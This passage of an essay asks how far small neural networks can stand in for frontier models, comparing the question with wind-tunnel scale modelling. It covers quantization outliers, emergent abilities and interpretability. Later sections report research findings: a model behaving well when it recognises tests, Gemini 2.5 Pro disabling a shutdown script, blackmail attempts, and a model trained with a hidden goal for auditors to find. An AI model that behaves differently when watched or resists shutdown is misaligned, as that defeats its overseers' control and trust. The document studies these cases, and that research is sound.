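In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by training models of the same design with different settings. They began with 410 million parameters, but rounding did so little harm at that size that they moved to 6 billion. Rounding then lowered the average test score by 0.09 per cent when weight decay was set to 0.1, and by 1.36 per cent when it was set to 0.001. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, made the damage worse, while limiting the size of the training updates reduced it.

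The number format used in training also mattered. Both bf16 and fp16 use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range of magnitudes. Models trained in fp16 were more sensitive to rounding, and in one attention layer the rounding error was 6.9 times as large as with bf16. This fits the difference between BLOOM, trained in bf16, and OPT, trained in fp16.

Ahmadian and colleagues then used the best settings to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper gives slightly different figures for how rounding affected the largest model's performance, from a loss of 0.26 per cent to a gain of 0.08 per cent, but all are negligible. On three of the tests, the model lost 0.01 per cent, compared with a reported loss of about 42 per cent for OPT-66B. They concluded that outliers are not an inherent product of scale.

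The 52-billion-parameter model is good evidence that simple rounding can work far above the supposed threshold, but the evidence that these settings caused OPT's trouble is weaker. The worst loss reported for the controlled comparisons was below 2 per cent, far less than 42. Those runs were short, which may explain some of the gap because the damage grew during training, but OPT also differed in its data and design. For example, one set of parameters that training normally adjusts was fixed at 1 throughout OPT's 6-billion-parameter version.

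Ahmadian and colleagues also could not use Dettmers's definition of an outlier, because its threshold of 6 was too high to identify any outlier dimensions in their models. Adjusted versions of the outlier count did not clearly track the damage from rounding. Their experiment therefore shows that training affects the harm done by rounding, but not how training changes the model size at which Dettmers's outliers appear.

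Later research also links outliers to training. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) tested changes to the design and the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, in networks of up to 7 billion parameters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter network whose developers avoided the usual outliers by replacing Adam, the standard optimizer. Adam scales each parameter's update separately, and *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that attributes extreme activations partly to this kind of scaling.

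Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are the same phenomenon as Dettmers's outliers. Massive activations are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size but occur at a single token position, whereas Dettmers's outliers affected most positions in large models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) treats the outliers as the first observation of massive activations, but *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) regards them as distinct. Whether the phenomenon appears only above a certain model size depends on the definition, because *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports massive activations in every model that researchers had examined until then, with no size threshold.

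#### Comparison with the sphere

In both cases, researchers first linked an abrupt change to size or speed, then found that it also depended on a condition they had overlooked. Wieselsberger tested this by putting a screen in front of the same sphere, and Ahmadian's team tested it by changing the training of a network of the same size.

But smooth air only delays the drag crisis, which a sphere still reaches at a Reynolds number of about 385,000, whereas nobody has shown that a well-trained network must develop outliers at some larger size. Engineers could also treat turbulence as an error and correct for it because it belongs to the tunnel, but training settings shape the network itself. OPT's sensitivity to rounding is as real as BLOOM's tolerance, and networks have no equivalent of free air to show which result is correct. Dryden and colleagues could also place all their sphere measurements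 on one curve by combining the strength and scale of the turbulence, but no similar formula combines weight decay, number format and network size.

### Following the wrong labels

Few-shot learning can also change with size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with the labels swapped, so that an enthusiastic film review was marked negative and a hostile one positive. They then asked each model to label new reviews and scored its answers against the true labels. A model scores above 50 per cent if it relies on what it learned in training and below 50 per cent if it follows the examples.

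The researchers used six tasks with two possible labels each. They put 16 examples of each label in the prompt and swapped a growing share of the labels, from none to all. Each task had 100 test questions.

When every label in the prompt was swapped, small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above 50 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent; reversing every answer would have given it 9.7 per cent. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent. A researcher with only small models would have concluded that the labels in a prompt hardly matter, as an earlier study had suggested.

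PaLM is the cleanest comparison, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same data and training procedure. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. No version of GPT-3 scored clearly below 50 per cent, not even the one with 175 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the results. Jerry Wei and colleagues responded by classing all GPT-3 models as small, although the largest has nearly three times as many parameters as the middle PaLM model. This makes their claim that only large models follow swapped labels partly true by definition.

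Further training could also remove the effect. Flan-PaLM models are PaLM models with extra training on tasks written as instructions, and none of them scored below chance, even with every label swapped. The extra training strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meaning of the labels.

In a second experiment, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words, "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn them only from the examples. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did much better at 540 billion. On a hate-speech test, the improvement came between 8 and 62 billion. Instruction training, which hindered the model when labels were swapped, helped with meaningless ones. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version, did better than PaLM, and at 8 billion parameters it almost matched PaLM at 62 billion.

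Measuring accuracy can make a reversal look more abrupt than it is as networks grow, because a small shift in probabilities can change the answers to many questions at once when the top two answers are almost equally likely.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They called them emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models. For example, GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion.

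GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed a different one. PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no such change, so GPT-3's failure had not shown that the design was incapable of the task.

Jason Wei and colleagues noted that the size at which an ability appears may not be fixed, because better training data could make it appear in a smaller model. Large gaps between the available model sizes can also make progress look sudden. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports a significant jump in arithmetic performance between its two largest models, but the largest is more than 13 times the size of the next.

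#### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has L digits and the loss on each digit falls smoothly with the number of parameters. If the digits are independent,

chance of one correct digit: p = e^(−loss)

chance of a fully correct answer: p^L

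average number of wrong digits: L(1 − p)

The following example uses five-digit answers and a loss that falls to a third with each tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | One digit right | All five right | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.8 | 17% | 0.01% | 4.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.6 | 55% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.067 | 94% | 72% | 0.3 |

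The first tenfold increase in network size brings the largest improvement in single-digit accuracy, but raises the score for complete answers only from near zero to 5 per cent. The second brings a smaller improvement in single-digit accuracy but raises the score for complete answers to 37 per cent. The smallest network would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions. On a test with 100,000, it would get about 12 right, compared with one by guessing.

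Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both effects with models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication by the number of wrong digits, rather than by whether the whole answer was correct, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. However, they had only four model sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so they could not rule out a jump between those two sizes.

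They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on a published list involved just two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a two-way question is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The researchers also produced new "emergent abilities" in image networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

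The reply is convincing for long answers, where small errors on each digit multiply. The exact score is still useful, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Jason Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six tasks improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance, but they noted that this did not let them predict when the scores would rise. Multiplying errors cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, which need only one answer, so the cause there would have to be a cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a hidden quality grows steadily with the logarithm of size and the score switches from 0 to 1 when that quality passes a fixed value.

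#### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether jumps in performance come only from the scoring method by using continuous measures alongside accuracy. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, all began to improve only after the loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain value. The improvement past that point was gradual rather than a jump, but a developer whose models all had losses above it would still get no warning.

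*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps in BIG-Bench. They used a score that divides the total improvement by a typical step between sizes:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step)

for results that improve with size. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the emergence score is 85 / 10 = 8.5. This is below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation, improve abruptly even under other measures.

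*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small network's output changed abruptly at the same point in a single training run, which suggests a real reorganization. This does not show that networks also change abruptly with size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in the network's mechanism.

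### Different results from the same size

Training starts from random parameters, so two networks of the same size can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this variation could explain many sudden jumps in capability, because most studies train only one network at each size.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random starts for each network size. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. As the networks grew, the share in the successful group usually rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

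Suppose networks of four increasing sizes have a 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent chance of success. A laboratory that trains one network at each size has a 54 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. Another laboratory doing the same could see the jump at a different size, or see a larger network fail where a smaller one had succeeded. Neither could tell from its own results that the chance of success rises steadily with size.

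Zhao and colleagues checked whether the scoring method had created the two groups by replacing accuracy with the largest loss on any token of the answer, and the groups remained. They also found a real threshold. No network with fewer than three layers could handle the longer sums, but some with three layers did very well. Most networks succeeded only at much larger sizes, so an experimenter who trained one network per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

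To test language models without training each from scratch, the team reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models to random values. They then trained 80 copies of each model, each with a different random start, on news text mixed with 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. Copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. Some failed to give valid answers and scored near zero, while others scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around chance or better. The smaller model's loss on the questions also split into two groups, but its training loss did not, so the split would not have been visible in an ordinary loss curve.

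An average can hide a change as well as exaggerate one. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the wrong rule. If 70 per cent of the six-layer networks had learned the correct rule, the two sizes would have had about the same average despite behaving quite differently.

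These experiments used either toy networks or small language models whose last layers the researchers reset before training the whole model further. They show that random variation can produce sudden jumps, but not how often it does so in frontier models.

### Gradual changes and reversed rankings

Some properties, such as the relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads, change gradually with size, and others, such as how well refusal directions transfer between models, hardly change. A gradual change can still mislead a developer if it reverses a ranking. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with Muon, a newer optimizer that lowers the loss faster during the main training. After fine-tuning, AdamW gave better results once the main training had used enough text, and larger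 networks reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. A developer who chose an optimizer using short runs on small networks could pick the one that does worse at full scale.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the networks' predictions survive fine-tuning, which disturbs the scores a network gives to possible tokens. They divided the correct token's lead over the wrong tokens by the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. If the correct token is 6 points ahead and the wrong scores have a spread of 2, the ratio is 3, and a small disturbance is unlikely to change the answer. The ratio was higher with Muon than with AdamW after training on little text, but lower after training on a lot.

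The proof of a similar trend covers only a simple linear network after a single update, with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW. A developer could not have detected the reversal from the main training loss, because that loss measures performance before fine-tuning.

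## How far the comparison between wind tunnels and neural networks holds

AI researchers use the term "wind tunnel" for both preliminary tests on small networks and artificial tasks. *MiniCPM* (2024), which describes a small language model for personal devices, compares its preliminary tests to those of aircraft designers. Its developers used small networks to choose training settings such as the learning rate, because they expected many aspects of training to be the same at every size. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) calls an artificial task a "computational wind tunnel". In it, a network learns to turn one string into another, or the reverse. Several first strings can lead to the same second string, so the reverse task has more than one right answer. Because the strings are random, nothing else makes one direction harder. "Bayesian wind tunnels" are also artificial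 tasks, chosen because the correct answer is known exactly.

A wind tunnel is a cheap trial in the first sense and a controlled test in the second. Neither sense depends on dynamic similarity, so the parallel between scale effects in air and in neural networks needs a separate defence.

### The universality argument

The broadest reason to trust small networks is the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in *Zoom In* (2020) but called it speculative. As an example, they showed that several image networks of different designs had units that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. If the hypothesis were true, researchers could compile a catalogue of features that applied to many networks. Otherwise, they would have to study a few important networks one by one, and start again whenever developers replaced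 them.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks represent data more similarly as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. One reason it gives is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to a more capable network. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues listed the items that each network represents as most similar to a given item, and measured how much the lists overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with a leading image network, but the overlap reached only 0.16, where 1 means identical lists. With ten items in each list, that is fewer than two in common. The paper leaves open whether the remaining difference is noise or something important.

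The hypothesis that networks converge as they become more capable supports inferences from one large network to another better than inferences from a toy network to a frontier model, because the least capable networks should differ most from the rest. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Agarwal that fits this, in which directions transferred between models of different designs worked for most concepts above about 1.7 billion parameters, but less well below that. However, Armstrong's two smallest models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97 and 102 per cent of the refusal effect, so any such limit depends on the method or the concept.

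A second objection is that two networks can contain the same information but use it differently. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Usama and Chang (2026) found information that researchers could read from several models but that had little influence on the models' predictions. Armstrong's refusal experiments avoid this problem because the transferred direction changed what the target model did. But refusal is a single behaviour, and in broader settings it can involve several directions.

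Small networks can be worth studying even if universality is false. *the pea the mouse and the llm*, an online essay, accepts that some mechanisms in frontier models may never appear in toy networks, but defends toy networks as the field's first proper laboratory. A researcher who trains a small network to compute a logical formula can check whether the network follows the formula's structure or finds a shortcut, and whether other training runs produce the same mechanism. This defence includes no prediction about frontier models.

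### The argument for studying frontier models directly

Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the modular addition network, made the opposite case with his colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they wrote that they had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and now preferred problems in current models where they could measure progress. They did not count toy networks or GPT-2 small among the most useful things to study, because a researcher could too easily end up "studying weird quirks that will not generalise". They thought good projects on small networks were possible, but wanted a stronger justification for them.

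The DeepMind team's main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Its rate of misaligned behaviour, or behaviour its developers did not intend, had dropped to zero in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations linked to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The DeepMind team acknowledged that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, which could have caused some of the rise, but did not think this had happened.

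Before 2025, researchers had seen hardly any behaviour of this kind in a real model, so they could not have discovered it by examining GPT-2 small. This is a strong reason to look for new problems in frontier models, but a weaker reason to do all later work on them. After finding emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, for example, researchers reproduced it in a model with half a billion parameters.

Researchers who study frontier models also have to extrapolate. The DeepMind team wants methods that will work on more capable future models, and it treated Sonnet 4.5 as the best available substitute for them. A substitute of any size can mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only detects open admissions of lying, which would do well in tests with such admissions but fail against a model that deceives strategically.

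Much of the criticism of the DeepMind team concerned its aims rather than the size of the networks. Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that complete understanding was still worth pursuing because it makes it much easier to tell what is really going on. He pointed to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and describe the network more faithfully. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a network's internals, yet must compete with them on the same tasks, so researchers keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps them understand the network. A commenter on the DeepMind post added that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team had conceded that undirected research might produce the most important insights and wanted some researchers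 to do it, but thought that too many already preferred it.

### What makes a scale model informative

Knowing why scale models work helps to decide which of these arguments the history of wind tunnels supports. Sterrett, in *Scale Modeling*, explains the reasoning with a school exercise. A student 1.5 metres tall casts a 2-metre shadow, and a tree casts a 12-metre shadow. The sun's rays reach both at the same angle, so the ratio of height to shadow is the same, and the student can work out that the tree is 9 metres tall without knowing the angle.

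A scale model works the same way, but with dimensionless ratios such as the Reynolds number instead of ratios of lengths. Sterrett therefore considers similarity objective, but, like Buckingham, she stresses in *Similarity and dimensional analysis* (2009) that systems are similar only with respect to a particular behaviour.

Michael Weisberg proposed a looser account in his book *Simulation and Similarity* (2013). A model resembles its target, in this account, to the extent that they share the features that matter to the modeller. In simplified form,

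similarity = shared features / (shared features + features of the model only + features of the target only)

where each feature has a weight. If the three groups have weights of 6, 1 and 3, the similarity is 0.6. A modeller who considers the target's extra features three times as important gets 0.375 for the same two objects.

One of Weisberg's main examples is a model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a plan to dam parts of the bay. Sterrett objects that matching features does not explain why this model worked. For example, a list of shared features would not have told the engineers how long a day in the bay should last in the model. The model was a thousandth of the bay's length but a hundredth of its depth. As Sterrett explains, engineers exaggerate the depth of such models because the water would otherwise be so shallow that the bottom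 would affect it far too much. For waves in shallow water, the length in the Froude number is the depth, so equal Froude numbers require speeds that are √(1/100), or a tenth, of those in the bay. Water that covers a thousandth of the distance at a tenth of the speed needs a hundredth of the time, so a day in the bay took about 14 minutes in the model.

Because matching the Froude number was not enough, the engineers also attached about 250,000 copper strips to the bottom of the model and adjusted them until its tides agreed with measurements from the real bay.

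Interpretability researchers often reason as Weisberg describes. They note that a small network and a large one both have attention heads, induction heads and overlapping features, and infer that they probably work alike in other ways. This is reasonable when nobody knows the relevant ratios, but a long list of similarities does not tell a researcher which others to expect.

### The missing ratio

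Sterrett describes two ways to find the ratios that matter. The first starts from the equations that govern the system. Developers know a network's equations exactly, and they used this approach to derive maximal update parametrization, the rules for adjusting training settings to a network's width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) points out that, oddly, the best settings soon stop changing as networks become wider, while the function that the network computes keeps changing for much longer. Developers depend on this difference, because if a small network computed the same function as a large one, the large one would be pointless. The paper does not explain why the settings behave this way. Circuits are part of how a network computes its function, so settings carrying over from small networks to large ones is little evidence that circuits do too.

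The second way, dimensional analysis, does not help with neural networks because their numbers of layers, parameters and training tokens already have no units. Engineers can make up for a model aircraft's small size by using denser air, but a small network can match a large one in all these numbers only by becoming equally large.

Some combination of these numbers might still determine a particular mechanism, as Geoffrey Ingram Taylor's combination of eddy strength and size determined the drag of spheres, but researchers would have to find it by experiment. Compute is an obvious candidate, since the measures of interpretability improved with it in networks with built-in labelled concepts. But even for those networks, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, the company's account of its own model, calls total compute an incomplete description of a training run.

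### Differences other than size

A well-made scale model has the same shape as the aircraft, but small networks usually differ from frontier models in much more than size. GPT-2 small learned only to predict web text collected before 2019. Developers train frontier models on much more text and then train them further to follow instructions, solve problems step by step and use other software. Toy networks learn a different task altogether. If a circuit in GPT-2 small is missing from a frontier model, size is only one possible reason. Bairstow similarly argued that scale was only one possible reason for wind tunnel and flight test results to disagree.

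A size series removes most of these differences, but its models usually lack the later training that a frontier model receives. An omission that makes no difference in a small network may also matter in a larger one. Similarly, the Sperry Messenger's fittings hardly affected its drag until the Reynolds number reached that of flight.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose something closer to a true scale model. They want governments to require large AI companies to release small "analog models", trained in a similar way to their largest models and distilled from them. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce a large network's outputs. This would give outside researchers parameters to study without forcing companies to publish their most valuable models. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that safety and interpretability methods developed on smaller models already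 generalize effectively.

Distillation, however, matches the networks' outputs rather than how they compute them. For example, networks using the Clock and Pizza algorithms gave the same answers to every sum. Someone with access to the large model would still have to check whether the analog model works the same way.

These differences matter less if the aim is to study a general phenomenon. *Models of machines and models of phenomena* (2004), also by Sterrett, distinguishes models of phenomena, such as the onset of turbulence, from models that predict the performance of a particular machine. Reynolds's glass tubes showed that flow can change abruptly, and under what conditions, without resembling any particular water main. The Sperry Messenger model had to resemble the actual airplane because it was used to predict that airplane's performance. The toy networks that store five features in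 two dimensions are more like Reynolds's tubes. They show that training can produce superposition and that sparse features encourage it, but they cannot show which features overlap in Claude.

### Measurements on the full-size network

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over aeronautical engineers. If they have a large network's parameters, they can record every activation, then rerun the same input with a single number changed. No test pilot could repeat a flight exactly with one small patch of the boundary layer altered. In GPT-3, just the outputs of the 96 layers amount to about 1.2 million numbers per token, 12,288 from each layer.

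Interpretability researchers who want to understand an existing large network can use a small network to form a hypothesis and then test it on the large one, so they don't need dynamic similarity. NACA's engineers needed it because they had to predict the drag of aircraft that nobody had built. A developer who wants to know what mechanisms the next model will have is in the same position as those engineers, because that model has no activations to record yet.

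Activations can also be hard to use even when researchers have access to them. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Examining the internals of a model that large took a lot of resources, so the team first read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. This reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

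Changing activations can also mislead researchers. When they switch off one component of a network, others may compensate, which the DeepMind team calls self-repair. The component then seems less important than it was. Bacon and Reid had a related problem when the wire they attached to a sphere changed the flow they wanted to measure.

### Forces and explanations

A wind tunnel's balance measures force. Engineers may disagree about what the measurement means, as Eiffel and Föppl did, but the Göttingen group could raise its tunnel's speed and see the same fall in drag. Interpretability research instead produces explanations, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how accurate those are.

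Sparse autoencoders illustrate the difficulty. Researchers can measure how well one reconstructs a network's activations, and the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving the balance between accuracy and the number of features in use. They later concluded that they had learned little from this, because nobody could say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would let them do. Larger autoencoders also captured concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error was not just noise. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) adds that some features have no clear meaning, and warns against relying on a model's own account of its reasoning.

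An explanation can still lead to measurable predictions. As evidence that a feature is a sign of test awareness, the DeepMind team prefers results such as a change in how often a model attempts blackmail when researchers add a direction derived from prompts about tests. The team would not accept the feature just because it is active on the right texts.

Another option is to create a case with a known answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. This tests an explanation much as Bacon and Reid's falling spheres tested a drag coefficient. But the training data included some obviously suspicious documents, and some of the researchers succeeded largely by searching that data. The DeepMind team doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal.

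Christopher Pincock's account of scale models fits this situation better than Sterrett's. His *Concrete Scale Models, Essential Idealization, and Causal Explanation* examines laboratory models of the waves that landslides cause when they fall into water. These models misrepresent some causes of the waves, but Pincock argues that experiments can show that a model represents others correctly. Engineers sort the claims a model suggests into types and accept only some of them. He thinks this is enough for limited causal explanations.

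Heller (2011) describes how engineers support such claims for landslide waves. One method is a scale series, in which they repeat an experiment at several sizes and compare the results after scaling them up. If the results stop changing above a certain size, engineers can neglect scale effects in larger models, at least for that result. Training neural networks at several sizes can serve the same purpose.

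Olsson and colleagues sorted their claims about induction heads in a similar way. Under Pincock's approach, researchers could accept that these heads cause some in-context learning in small networks with MLPs without accepting that they cause most of it. Researchers could not extend either claim to the largest networks in the study, where Olsson and colleagues did not remove any heads.
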